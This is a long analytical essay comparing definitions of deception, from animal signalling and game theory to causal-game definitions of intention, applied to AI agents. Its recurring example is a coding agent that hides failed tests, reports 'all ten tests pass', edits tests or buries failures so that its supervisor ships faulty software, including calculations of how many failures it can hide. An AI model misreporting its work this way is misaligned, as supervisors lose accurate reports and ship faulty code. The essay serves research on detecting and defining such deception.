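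Sarkadi defends the approach by arguing that a theory of deception has to describe the deceiver's mind, because studying only a deceiver's inputs and outputs "will most likely tell us nothing" about its hidden goals. In Sarkadi's example, someone who hates tea drinks it every day in front of a friend so that the friend will think they like it. All the friend's evidence supports the wrong conclusion. Even the survey *AI Deception*, which defines deception by its effects, accepts that analysing intentions remains essential when a model's goals are openly adversarial or its written reasoning suggests manipulation.

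The tea example supports a slightly weaker claim. The friend is misled because the tea-drinker controls everything the friend sees. Someone who watched the same person order a drink when no friend was there would learn the truth from behaviour. Engineers can make similar comparisons, for example by changing who an agent thinks will read its report. The method fails if the agent can tell which situation is the test, and then Sarkadi's objection applies in full.

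## Can deception be defined without intentions?

Biologists can't ask an animal what it intended, so they define deception by how a signal affects the receiver and what the sender gains. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris*, for example, copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists routinely call this deception, although the traditional definition doesn't cover it because the female presumably has no view about what the male believes. Some AI researchers have borrowed the biologists' definition because it seems to avoid the question of what a language model believes or wants.

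### Signals that mislead and pay

In the 1970s and 1980s, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that animals signal to influence one another, and that informing the receiver is only one way to do so. On this view, a signal deceives if it leads the receiver to act as though something false were true and this benefits the sender.

In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms formalized the idea mathematically, using the sender-receiver game that David Lewis had described in 1969. The sender sees the true state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Both get payoffs that depend on the state and the action.

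The signals mean nothing at first. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay on these games, explains that if both players want the receiver to get the right answer, they settle on a convention that ties each signal to a state. If the sender gains only when the receiver is wrong, no convention forms, because the sender has a reason to break any pattern the receiver could use. Deception therefore needs players whose interests partly agree. The players don't need minds, because a payoff can be anything that makes a behaviour more common, such as offspring for a firefly or reward in training for a language model.

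Skyrms measures what a signal *m* tells the receiver about a state *q* by how much it changes the probability of that state. Artiga and Paternotte (2018), in *Deception: a functional account*, write the measure as

I(*m*, *q*) = log₂ [P(*q* | *m*) / P(*q*)].

The result is positive if the signal makes the state more likely and negative if less likely. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Skyrms calls a signal deceptive if the sender systematically sends such misinformation and this benefits the sender and harms the receiver. He measures benefit and harm against what each player would have got if the receiver had known the truth.

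The traditional definition of deception requires an intention to mislead, which excludes signals that mislead by accident. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis explain that requiring a benefit to the sender can exclude them too. If the sender benefits from misleading the receiver, natural selection or learning will sustain the signal, so the receiver is not misled by accident.

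### Functional definitions for AI

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind applied the biological definition of deception to language models in 2021. Under this definition, the receiver of a signal, which may be silence, responds in a way that benefits the sender. The response would be appropriate if the signal meant that some condition held, but the condition doesn't hold. An agent's false report that "all ten tests pass" meets this definition because the supervisor ships the program, which would be sensible if the tests had passed, and the agent gets credit for finishing.

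In a 2024 review, Peter Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They don't require an AI system to have goals in the way people do, although "in pursuit of" sounds like intention. They look for a pattern of behaviour that tends to create false beliefs and results from optimising for something other than the truth.

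The November 2025 survey *AI Deception* has a more detailed definition with six elements: a signaler (the sender), a receiver, a signal, an action, a benefit and time. The receiver gets a signal, forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The action benefits the sender, or could do so.
- The action is a rational response to the receiver's belief.
- The receiver's belief differs from the sender's, whether or not it is true.

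Deception can build up over many messages. The survey calls it sustained deception when the receiver's beliefs keep departing from reality in a way that helps the sender.

The third condition is odd in a definition meant to avoid mental states, because nobody can apply it without knowing what the sender believes. It does exclude an agent that misreads its log, since the agent and the supervisor end up with the same false belief. But the definition still covers cases that plainly aren't deception. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that its program works and attaches the complete log. The supervisor, who knows more than the agent, uses the log to find and fix a fault in the program, and the agent gets a better score. All three conditions hold, because her belief differs from the agent's, she acts rationally on it and the agent benefits. Yet the agent has only informed her. Requiring her belief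 to be false would exclude this case.

The first condition is also loose, since almost any report could benefit an agent somehow. The survey partly addresses this with three signs that a falsehood is a strategy and not an error. The sender produces it more often when the sender benefits more from it, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably affects what the receiver believes and does.

Engineers could test for the first sign by giving an agent the same failing program in two conditions, one where the supervisor's approval raises the agent's score and one where it makes no difference. If the agent hides the failures more often when approval raises its score, the benefit is influencing its reports. Shkolnikov's two coins, which sometimes produce a misleading message by chance, would show no difference between the conditions. But an agent with a fixed habit of ending on good news would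 also show no difference, even if it had picked up the habit in training because the good news fooled the people grading it.

The survey also allows the receiver to be a program. It counts an agent as deceiving an automatic evaluation if the agent alters tests so that its code passes. On this view, the release script that ships software whenever a report contains the right words would also be a target of deception. This is convenient for studying cheating on tests, but it stretches "belief" to cover whatever a script does with its input.

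### What if the supervisor knows the agent's habits?

Skyrms and Park both require the receiver to be misled, and whether that happens turns out to depend on how much she knows about the sender. Suppose a supervisor starts with a credence of 0.8 that a program is sound. The agent always sends a reassuring report when the program is sound. When it is faulty, the agent sends a reassuring report a quarter of the time and a warning otherwise. The supervisor knows all this. After a reassuring report, her credence that the program is sound should be

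P(sound | reassuring) = (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.8 / 0.85 ≈ 0.94.

She gets a reassuring report 85% of the time, and her credence rises to 0.94. The other 15% of the time she gets a warning, and her credence drops to zero. Her average credence is therefore 0.85 × 0.94 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.8, the same as before the report.

This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. For any set of reports *m*,

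Σ P(*m*) × P(sound | *m*) = Σ P(sound and *m*) = P(sound).

A supervisor who knows the agent's policy and reasons correctly can't be made more optimistic on average, whatever that policy is. If the agent hides more failures, she gives its reassurance less weight. In fact, the reports reduce her uncertainty, measured by entropy, from 0.72 bits to an average of 0.27.

She can still be wrong in particular cases. Out of 100 programs, 20 are faulty, and the agent hides the fault in five of those 20. When it does, her credence that the program is faulty falls from 20% to about 6%, and Skyrms's measure gives −1.77 bits for the true state. But she would correctly estimate that five of the 85 reassuring reports hide a fault.

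The result becomes stranger if the agent hides every failure. All its reports are then reassuring, so she learns nothing from them and her credence stays at 0.8. No report carries misinformation in Skyrms's sense, so by this definition the agent never deceives her, even though an agent that admits three-quarters of its failures sometimes does.

An agent that wanted its programs shipped would choose something in between. If the supervisor ships only when her credence is at least 0.9, the agent can hide up to 44% of its failures without pushing her credence below that threshold. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, which means choosing what to reveal in order to influence a listener who reasons correctly. The survey treats it as a form of deception, even though the listener may know exactly what the sender is doing.

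The fireflies raise the same problem. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a version in which a male entering a new area has a one in three chance of finding a mate, a one in six chance of finding a predator, and a one in two chance of finding neither. When only potential mates flash, a flash makes him certain of a mate, and the first predators to copy the signal exploit that certainty. But suppose males evolve to respond as if they knew that predators flash too. They then correctly treat a flash as a two-thirds chance of a mate and a one-third chance of a predator. The predator's flash seems to inform the male, because it raises his estimate of the danger from one in six to one in three, yet some males still fly over and get eaten.

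A developer could exploit this by disclosing that its agent hides a quarter of its failures, then claiming that the agent can't deceive anyone who has read the disclosure. The essay quotes a business executive who made much the same excuse, asking whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows about it.

### Can anyone deceive a well-informed receiver?

Fallis and Lewis think deception can be defined without intentions. They accept Skyrms's general idea but argue that he gets the details wrong, starting with his definition of misinformation. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under the first cup rises from a third to a half. If it is under the second, the probability of a false state has gone up, so Skyrms would say you have been misled, even though you have correctly ruled out the third cup. Fallis and Lewis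 propose instead that a signal is misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

This standard applies to single signals, so a signal can mislead the supervisor even if her beliefs are right on average. When the agent hides one of its five faults, her credence in the truth falls and she is misled. If the agent also gains, it has deceived her, even though she knew the policy. Fallis and Lewis show that this can happen at equilibrium. In their example, females of an imaginary species signal whether they live on land, in water or both. About a fifth of the land-dwelling females claim to be amphibious, and about a fifth of the amphibious females claim to live only on land. The males know this, but their best response is still to take both kinds to the beach, which is what those females prefer, so the females have no reason to stop.

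Fallis and Lewis's standard doesn't help with the fireflies or with the agent that hides every failure. In 2019 they accepted that the predator's flash is not deceptive once males have adapted to it, and called it merely sneaky. They changed their minds in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), which gives a new account of what signals mean. On that account, mimicry does mislead the receiver.

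In another approach, described in the essay on lying, Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett take a signal's meaning from the part of the game where both players gain from communicating. The flash then means "a mate is here", because males and females of the same species both benefit from that message, so the predator's flash is false. By the same reasoning, "all ten tests pass" gets its meaning from the cases where agent and supervisor both want an accurate report. It stays false in the other cases, however well the supervisor knows the agent's record, so the developer's notice would be no defence. But a rule about false signals won't catch "the eight core tests pass", because that report is true.

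Accuracy is also harder to measure than it sounds. A commenter on the essay imagines someone searching for an object that could be to the north, south, east or west. Two-thirds of witnesses are helpful and the rest point in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, but an unhelpful witness says "south". The searcher's credence in south rises from a quarter to two-thirds, so he walks the wrong way. But his credence in north also rises, from a quarter to a third, because he knows that the witness may be lying. He is better informed according to the logarithmic rule, which depends only on the probability he gives to the truth, but worse informed according to the Brier rule, which adds up the squared errors for all four directions (0.89 against 0.75, where lower is better). Fallis and Lewis don't choose between these rules because both give the same result for their examples, though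 not for this one.

Fallis and Lewis also object to how Skyrms measures the sender's gain. In one of their games, the sender gets 4 from a misleading signal and would get nothing if the receiver knew the truth, so Skyrms counts the signal as beneficial. But the sender could have got 12 from an uninformative signal, so sending the misleading one may be a mistake that selection will remove. For a coding agent, this means comparing the payoff from reporting "all ten tests pass" with the payoff from a vague report as well as an honest one. Fallis and Lewis also drop the requirement that the receiver lose out, because people often deceive others to help them.

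Two other philosophers have proposed criteria other than misinformation. Peter Godfrey-Smith calls a use of a signal deceptive if receivers would stop relying on the signal were that use more common. This works if the supervisor needs a credence of 0.9 to ship, since she would stop trusting an agent that hid more than 44% of its failures. But if she would ship at 0.7, the agent could hide every failure without changing her behaviour, so nothing it did would count as deceptive. Gregory McWhirter calls a sender deceptive if it gains by using a signal differently from the average sender. This suits a single rogue agent in an honest group, but it suits AI less well in general, because a company may run thousands of copies of one agent that all hide failures at the same rate, and then no copy departs from the average.

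A definition of deception can also be too broad. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that functional theories such as Skyrms's wrongly label some fully cooperative signalling as deceptive. He treats a sender and receiver whose interests overlap but aren't identical as jointly managing a channel with limited capacity. For example, if a status light can only be red or green, and green has to cover both "perfect" and "a few formatting warnings", it will sometimes raise the supervisor's credence in the wrong one, even if she helped design the light.

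### Deception as a function

Artiga and Paternotte have a more basic objection to defining deception by the sender's gain. Some deception benefits the target, and some harms the deceiver, as when someone spreads a damaging rumour and ends up looking like a gossip. They couldn't find real examples of animals harming themselves by deceiving, so they invented some. If such cases are possible, benefits and harms may be common features of deception but can't be part of its definition.

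One proposal is that something is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming and succeeds. Its function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is their function. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it mistakes a shadow for a predator has misinformed the group. But such calls exist because they usually warn of real predators, so this one is an error rather than deception. For human speech, the function can come from what the speaker intends.

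This definition would let engineers ask why an agent writes the reports it does, instead of what it meant by them. Suppose training made a model more likely to write "all ten tests pass" because graders believed this false claim and gave it higher marks. The behaviour then exists because it misled people, so it is deceptive even if nothing inside the model resembles an intention. If graders instead liked the confident tone and would have given the same marks had they known about the failures, the report is still false, but its function is not to mislead. A developer could in principle distinguish these cases by repeating part of the training with graders who can see the test log. This would be expensive, and training may have reinforced the behaviour for several reasons at once.

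The 2018 definition left "misinforming" vague, and critics objected to both obvious readings. If it means causing a false belief, nothing can deceive an insect that has no beliefs. If it means shifting probabilities in Skyrms's sense, many cases of merely hiding the truth count as deception. Artiga and Paternotte reply in *Deception as Mimicry* (2023) that the target must end up representing something false, which they think takes no sophisticated mental abilities. The deceiver brings this about by partly copying something else. A stick insect copies a twig, and a liar copies what an honest speaker would say. An AI agent that falsely reports "All ten tests pass" does the same, because its supervisor can't tell the report from that of an agent whose tests did pass.

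They also separate deceiving from hiding the truth. A camouflaged moth deceives a bird that already thinks there is no prey around, because the moth maintains the bird's false belief. If the bird has no view, the moth only keeps it ignorant. By this standard, an agent that doesn't mention its failed tests deceives a supervisor who assumes that everything passed, but not one who has no belief either way.

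Artiga and Paternotte think game theory tends to lead people to the wrong definitions, because the players in its games usually have no beliefs that could be false. One of their examples is almost identical to Augustine's case of the betrayer, who sends a true signal that leaves the hearer with a false belief.

### Receivers who reason coarsely

The economists Ettinger and Jehiel keep the equilibrium but change the assumptions about the receiver. In *Towards a Theory of Deception* (2005), players know only how others behave on average across a group of situations. *A Theory of Deception* (2010) requires this coarse knowledge to be correct and assumes that people adopt the simplest explanation that fits it. Ettinger and Jehiel compare the result to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and neglect their circumstances.

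Suppose a coding agent does nine small jobs for every large one. It always reports honestly on the small jobs and always hides failures on the large ones. A fifth of all the programs are faulty. A supervisor who looks at the agent's whole record sees that it hides one failure in ten. After a reassuring report, her credence that the program is sound is about 0.98. That is correct on average across all reassuring reports, but the correct figure for large jobs is 0.8. The agent can go on misleading her about the jobs that matter most without ever contradicting what she knows.

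Ettinger and Jehiel tested this kind of behaviour in a game of twenty rounds, one of which counted more than the others. In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2019), some receivers faced human senders who gained from their mistakes, and others faced a machine that always told the truth. After each round the receiver learned whether the sender had lied. The published version (2021) reports that about a quarter of the time, the human senders told the truth until the important round and then lied. This paid better than the other strategies observed. Most receivers showed no caution in the important round if the sender hadn't lied before. The standard theory, in which everyone reasons perfectly, predicted neither result. The data fitted a model in which three-quarters of people reason coarsely.

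The equilibrium problem may matter less in practice than in theory, because real supervisors rarely know an agent's exact policy and Levine's research suggests that most people begin by assuming honesty. The drawback is that whether a report is deceptive now depends on how its reader groups past reports. If one supervisor keeps separate records for large and small jobs and another doesn't, the same report could deceive only the second. Deception probably depends on the reader anyway, but this means engineers can't label a report as deceptive or honest without saying who is reading it. Ettinger and Jehiel also still describe deception as choosing actions to cause and exploit mistaken inferences, which sounds a lot like intention.

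### Measuring what the listener loses

Another way to define deception without intentions is to look only at the listener. *Formalizing Deception* imagines a police officer, Alice, who has to decide whether a suspect, Bob, is guilty. An observer, Judy, wants what Alice wants but knows the truth. A piece of evidence is deceptive if Judy would prefer Alice to decide without it. *Formalizing Deception* acknowledges that this definition has awkward results. If Bob is innocent but was the last person seen with the victim, that fact counts as deceptive because it makes a wrong conviction more likely. If he invents a better alibi and Alice believes it, the lie doesn't count as deceptive because it helps her reach the right decision.

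Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, developed a similar idea for machine learning. They list several reasons for not simply checking whether statements are true. Speakers can't say everything, true statements can mislead, and a false statement can correct a worse mistake or lead someone to a better decision. So they score a speaker by the listener's regret:

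Regret = (expected reward from acting on the earlier beliefs) − (expected reward from acting after the conversation).

The paper gives the two terms in the opposite order, but its explanation requires this one. The speaker counts as deceptive if the regret is positive, meaning the listener would have been better off without the conversation, and as "altruistic" if it is negative. The reward can be how well the listener's decision turns out, how accurate the listener's beliefs are, or a mix of both.

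To see whether this matches ordinary judgements, Abdulhai and colleagues showed 50 people ten conversations in each of three settings: a house sale, a nutrition consultation and small talk between colleagues. People rated how deceptive each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the correlation between their ratings and each measure.

| Setting | Regret about decisions | Regret about beliefs | Combined regret | GPT-4's ratings |
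|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

In every setting, people's ratings followed the effect on beliefs more closely than the effect on decisions. This fits the ordinary idea that deception is about false belief and that harm is a common result. The combined measure did best, but its weights came from a regression, which gave it an advantage over the language model. Even so, it accounts for only about half of the variation in ratings in the house sale and about 14% in the nutrition setting. People were evidently also responding to something else, and the speaker's apparent motive is an obvious candidate.

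The regret also depends heavily on what the listener's decision is compared with. Suppose the supervisor who needs a credence of 0.9 to ship gains 1 for shipping a sound program and loses 9 for shipping a faulty one. Without any reports, she would ship nothing. With an agent that hides a quarter of its failures, she ships 80 sound programs and five faulty ones out of 100, for a total of 80 − 45 = 35. On the faulty programs, she has regret and the agent is deceptive. Over all 100, she is 35 better off than she would be without reports, so the agent is altruistic. But she is 45 worse off than she would be with a fully honest agent, which would have earned her 80.

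*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a paper on defending agents against deception, instead compares how the victim did with how she would have done with a theory of mind good enough to detect the bluff. Our supervisor already knows the agent's policy and still finds it worth shipping after a reassuring report, so by this standard she may have lost nothing.

In the later paper *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measure how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth after each message, which they call belief misalignment. They avoid the equilibrium problem by assuming a naive listener, who treats any statement as very likely to be true. The measure matched human judgements better than the alternatives they tried. They used it to estimate that eight language models were deceptive in about 26% of dialogue turns, even when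 the models' instructions seemed harmless.

That figure measures how often a trusting listener would have been misled, as judged by another language model standing in for the listener. It doesn't measure how often the models were trying to mislead, so anyone who reads "deceptive" in the traditional sense will think the finding more alarming than it is. Comparing the two papers also requires care, because "deceptive regret" in the second means the size of any change in the listener's beliefs, so a good teacher would score highly on it.

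### What the sender expects

Information theory offers a definition that keeps the sender's beliefs but drops its desires. A message is deceptive if the sender expects it to make the receiver more surprised by the truth. Surprise here means −log₂ of the credence that the receiver gives to whatever turns out to be the case. In symbols, a message *s* is deceptive if

E[−log₂ *q*(ω | *s*)] > E[−log₂ *q*(ω)],

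where ω is the true state, *q* is the receiver's credence, and the sender works out both averages from its own beliefs about the world and about the receiver.

Suppose a coding agent is 99% sure that its program is faulty, and expects a reassuring report to raise its supervisor's credence that the program is sound from 0.8 to 0.94. Her expected surprise then rises from 2.3 bits to 4.0, so the report is deceptive. If the agent has misread its log and is 99% sure that the program is sound, it expects the same report to reduce her surprise from 0.34 bits to 0.13, so the report is an honest error. The definition also doesn't count it as deception when the agent shares a log in which the supervisor finds a fault it had missed. The agent may expect her to reach a different view from its own, but it doesn't expect the log to take her further from the truth.

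This definition covers misleading truths without needing a rule for what they imply, but the equilibrium problem partly remains. An agent that hides every failure, and knows that its supervisor knows this, doesn't expect its report to change her beliefs, so by this definition the report isn't deceptive. The definition also doesn't distinguish between aiming at an effect and merely foreseeing it. Suppose an agent has to list every failed test in a form with no room for comments. One test failed only because the test machine broke, and the agent expects the supervisor to blame the program. Under this definition, the agent deceives her when it fills in the form correctly.

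The definition does require the sender to have a model of the receiver's mind, so fireflies don't count as deceivers. To apply it to a language model, an engineer would need to find out what the model believes and what it thinks its reader believes.

### Four difficult cases

The definitions disagree most clearly about cases where false belief, benefit and harm come apart:

- **Honest error.** The agent misreads its log and reports that all ten tests pass. The supervisor ships a faulty program.
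- **Omission.** The agent knows that two tests failed and says nothing about them. The supervisor already assumed that all was well, goes on assuming it and ships the program, as she would have done anyway.
- **Kind falsehood.** The agent says that a healthy disk is about to fail, so that the supervisor will finally back up her work. The backup later saves her a month of effort, and the agent gains nothing.
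- **Odd starting beliefs.** Two tests fail, but the supervisor is convinced that eight do and is about to scrap the program. The agent tells her that only one fails. She believes it and keeps a program worth keeping.

For the table, assume that in every case except the honest error, the false belief is the reason for the agent's choice.

| Definition | Honest error | Omission | Kind falsehood | Odd starting beliefs |
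|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional (intention) | No | No, the false belief isn't new | Yes | Yes |
| Skyrms (misinformation that pays) | Yes, if it recurs and pays | No, her credence doesn't change | No | Yes, if the agent gains at her expense |
| The 2025 survey (three conditions) | No | Yes, if the agent gains | No | Yes, if the agent gains |
| Function of causing or maintaining a false belief | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
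| Regret about decisions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Expected surprise | No | No | Yes | Only if she now thinks two failures less likely |

Regret gives the wrong answer in all four cases if the aim is to match what most people mean by deception. A company that mainly wants to know whether an agent's reports lead to bad decisions should still measure regret, and should care about the honest error as much as the lie. It should call the result "harm from reports" rather than "deception".

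Artiga and Paternotte's functional definition agrees with ordinary usage in all four cases. But for a one-off message like the warning about the disk, the function can't come from a long history of similar messages. Artiga and Paternotte would have to take it from the speaker's intention, as they do with human lies. So when a language model thinks of something new, applying their definition still requires knowing what the model is trying to do.

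The omission is the hardest case for the other measures because the supervisor's beliefs don't change. Measures that compare beliefs before and after a message will always miss a false belief that the message only sustains. One remedy is to compare the supervisor's beliefs with what she would have believed after an honest report. She would then have known about the two failures, so the difference is large. The same comparison helps with the agent that hides every failure, and it would also make regret a more sensible measure. But someone has to decide what an honest report would have included.

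### What does dropping intention gain and lose?

The main advantage of defining deception without intentions is that engineers can measure it without deciding whether the agent has a mind. They can compare its reports with logs, ask readers what they believe and check what the agent was rewarded for. A definition based on function or benefit also covers learned habits that the traditional definition would exclude, such as a lean towards good news that an agent picked up because it fooled the graders. Under such a definition, the training process is what needs fixing.

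But benefit is hard to define for software. A firefly benefits from eating because it then has more offspring. A model in use may get no reward for anything it writes, so its "benefit" has to mean what training used to reward, what keeps customers subscribed or what advances one of the model's goals. The last option requires finding out the model's goals, which the functional approach was supposed to avoid. These definitions will also disagree about which outputs are deceptive, since an agent could please its customers with a report that training would have penalised.

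The larger problem with leaving out intentions is that it makes an agent's behavior harder to predict. Suppose a developer finds that an agent leaves failures out of its closing summary, and requires it to paste in the test results instead. If the agent only had a habit of writing cheerful summaries, this will probably fix the problem. If it aims to make its supervisor believe that all is well, it may edit the tests, bury the failures in the log or find another method the developer hasn't thought of. Until then, the two agents may have behaved identically, had the same effect on readers and received the same reward.

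Including intention in the definition of deception doesn't force engineers to appeal to inner mental life, because intention might itself have a functional definition. Someone who wants a result will usually change their method when the old one stops working, and will stop once they get the result another way. Ward and colleagues build on this kind of reasoning when they define intention by cause and effect. Engineers who use the simpler definitions would do well to publish two numbers: how far a report misled its readers, and how much more often the agent writes such reports when misleading readers benefits the agent.

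## Can deception be defined by cause and effect in a game?

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) keeps the traditional view that a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief, but defines belief and intention by how an agent would act if its circumstances were different. Applying the definition therefore requires a model of what would have happened in those circumstances.

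### What is a structural causal game?

Ward and colleagues use structural causal games. Hammond, Fox and colleagues developed these in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) by combining game theory with the mathematics of cause and effect. Each game is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Chance variables are facts that no player chooses, such as whether a program works. Decision variables are the players' choices, and utility variables are their payoffs. A solid arrow means that one variable influences another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the player can see when making it.

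Every variable except a decision comes with a rule that sets its value from the variables pointing to it. Each player supplies the rule for their own decisions by choosing a policy, which specifies what to do for each thing the player might see. The policies and the chance events together determine everything else in the diagram. An analyst can then change one variable, keep the chance events the same, and work out what would have been different.

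Some questions about such a game require more knowledge than others. An auditor can predict how often a supervisor ships faulty software using only data on which events occur together. To predict what the supervisor would do if someone forced the agent to report its failures, the auditor must also know what causes what. To determine whether she would have held back the program she shipped yesterday if the agent had reported its failures, the auditor must also know the exact rule that determines each variable. The definition of deception relies on questions of this last kind.

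In an example from Ward and colleagues, one player is strong or weak and another decides whether to attack. The test-report case can have the same structure.

| Part of the game | War game | Test-report case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variable | The signaller is strong (90%) or weak (10%) | All ten tests pass (90%) or two fail (10%) |
| Deceiver's decision | Defend or retreat | Report ten passes or report the failures |
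| Target's decision | Attack or don't attack | Hold the program back or ship it |
| Deceiver's payoff | 2 for avoiding attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak | 2 if the program ships, plus 1 for an accurate report |
| Target's payoff | 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one | 1 for shipping a sound program or holding back a faulty one |

In the test-report diagram, a dotted arrow runs from the test results to the agent's report, because the agent can see the log. Another runs from the report to the supervisor's decision. No arrow runs from the results to her decision, because she doesn't read the log. Solid arrows run from the results and her decision to both players' payoffs, and from the report to the agent's payoff.

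Suppose she ships unless the agent reports a failure. When two tests fail, the agent gets 2 for hiding the failures and 1 for admitting them, so it always reports ten passes. Even if she knows this, shipping is still her best choice, because nine programs in ten are sound. The two policies are therefore in equilibrium.

### Belief as acceptance

Philosophers sometimes distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means acting as though one were certain that it is true. Ward and colleagues treat the two as the same. Under their definition, an agent believes a proposition φ if it meets two conditions:

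- It acts as though it had observed that φ is true.
- It would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

To apply this to the supervisor, we add a dotted arrow from the test results to her decision, so that she can see the log. She would then ship the program if all ten tests passed and hold it back if any failed. Without the log she ships it, just as she would if she had seen ten passes. She therefore believes that all ten passed, and her belief is false when two have failed.

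The agent that hides every failure never misinforms the supervisor in Skyrms's sense, but it can deceive her under Ward's definition because she still acts as though the tests passed. Publishing the agent's habits would not rule out deception if she still found it worthwhile to ship.

This also means that nobody can believe both φ and its opposite. To believe φ, the supervisor has to act differently from how she would if she had observed that φ is false, but to believe the opposite, she has to act exactly as she would in that case.

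### The counterfactual test for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of intention. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent as the one it chose. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. But he would still want to start the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

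Let π be the policy that the agent follows and π′ an alternative. The agent intends an outcome only if

E[payoff under π] ≤ E[payoff under π′, with the outcome fixed as it would be under π],

where E is the average over the chance events. In the test-report case, π is to report ten passes every time and π′ is to report honestly.

- Always reporting ten passes earns the agent 3 when the program is sound and 2 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9.
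- Honest reporting earns 3 when the program is sound but only 1 when it is faulty, for an average of 2.8.
- If the program were going to ship anyway, honest reporting would earn 3 every time.

Since 2.9 is less than 3, the agent passes the test. It hides the failures to get the program shipped.

People often act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and get a tax deduction. She might also end up on the charity's mailing list. The definition lets the analyst fix several outcomes at once, but only the smallest set that satisfies the inequality, which leaves out the mailing list. It also means the coding agent intends the program to ship only when the program is faulty, since an honest agent would get a sound one shipped too.

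The 2023 war-game paper used an older rule, under which an agent intends the best possible outcome of any variable it influences on purpose. The 2024 paper gives a counterexample in which a video app's recommender does best when the user falls asleep with the app running. The recommender can't bring this about, but the older rule counts it as intended. The newer definition counts only outcomes that the agent believes its choice can affect.

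### The three conditions for deception

In the definition from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* restates, an agent S deceives a target T about φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The table applies these conditions to a program with two failed tests that the supervisor ships after reading the agent's report.

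| What the agent does | Does it intend her to ship? | Does she falsely believe that all tests pass? | Does it believe that they pass? | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports ten passes, to get the program shipped | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says "the eight core tests pass", to get the program shipped | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Always reports ten passes, out of habit | No | Yes | No | No |
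| Misreads the log, but would have reported any failures it saw | Possibly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reports the failures, but a software fault changes its message to "ten passes" | No | Yes | No | No |

The definition covers misleading truths without any rule for what a sentence implies, because it depends on what the supervisor does rather than the report's wording. It also distinguishes strategic reports from habitual ones. The habitual agent gains nothing from getting the program shipped, so it would have no reason to change its report if shipping were guaranteed.

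The last condition can conflict with the ordinary idea of belief. Under it, an agent that always reports ten passes doesn't believe its report, because it would say the same thing whatever the log showed. Suppose this agent misreads the log and sincerely believes all ten tests passed. Its report still doesn't depend on the results, so by this definition it has deceived the supervisor. Most people would say it had made an honest mistake, even though it would have lied if it had read the log correctly.

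An agent that never ran the tests may or may not count as believing its report that all ten passed. If it would have reported failures had it seen any, it is acting as though it had seen ten passes, so it counts as believing the report and is Augustine's rash speaker. If it would have reported ten passes whatever it saw, it doesn't believe the report and can be a deceiver. The traditional definition excludes both agents, since neither believes that a test failed.

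### Graphical criteria

The main technical result of *Honesty Is the Best Policy* is a set of graphical criteria, which let an analyst look for possible deception using only the arrows in the diagram. Two necessary conditions follow from the definitions:

- A path of arrows must run from the deceiver's decision, through the target's decision, to the deceiver's payoff.
- The target must not directly observe whether φ is true.

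The path condition comes from a theorem about intention in the 2024 paper. That paper covers games with a single decision-maker, but the theorem applies here if we hold the supervisor's policy fixed, so that her decision becomes another variable that responds to the report.

Suppose no path ran from the agent's report to her decision. Her decision would then be the same whatever the agent reported, so fixing it would change nothing, and the analyst could drop it from the set of fixed outcomes without affecting the inequality. Because the set must be the smallest that works, it can't include her decision, and so the agent can't intend that decision. The same is true if no path runs from her decision to the agent's payoff, because fixing her decision wouldn't change the payoff.

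The observation condition has a shorter proof. If the supervisor can see that two tests failed, she already acts as someone who has observed the failures. To believe that all ten passed, she would have to act differently.

Under this definition, deception is impossible if the diagram fails either condition, whatever the payoffs and probabilities, but meeting both conditions shows only that deception is possible. For example, an agent rewarded when the supervisor makes the right decision has the same path as one rewarded when she ships, but the first agent has every reason to be honest. Ward and colleagues also prove that for any diagram with the path, some choice of payoffs and probabilities makes the agent intend the outcome. An analyst who wants to know more therefore has to examine the payoffs and probabilities.

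An engineer could use the path condition when designing rewards. If software scores the agent's report against the test log, and the agent's reward doesn't depend on whether the program ships, the path doesn't exist.

### Experiments on agents and language models

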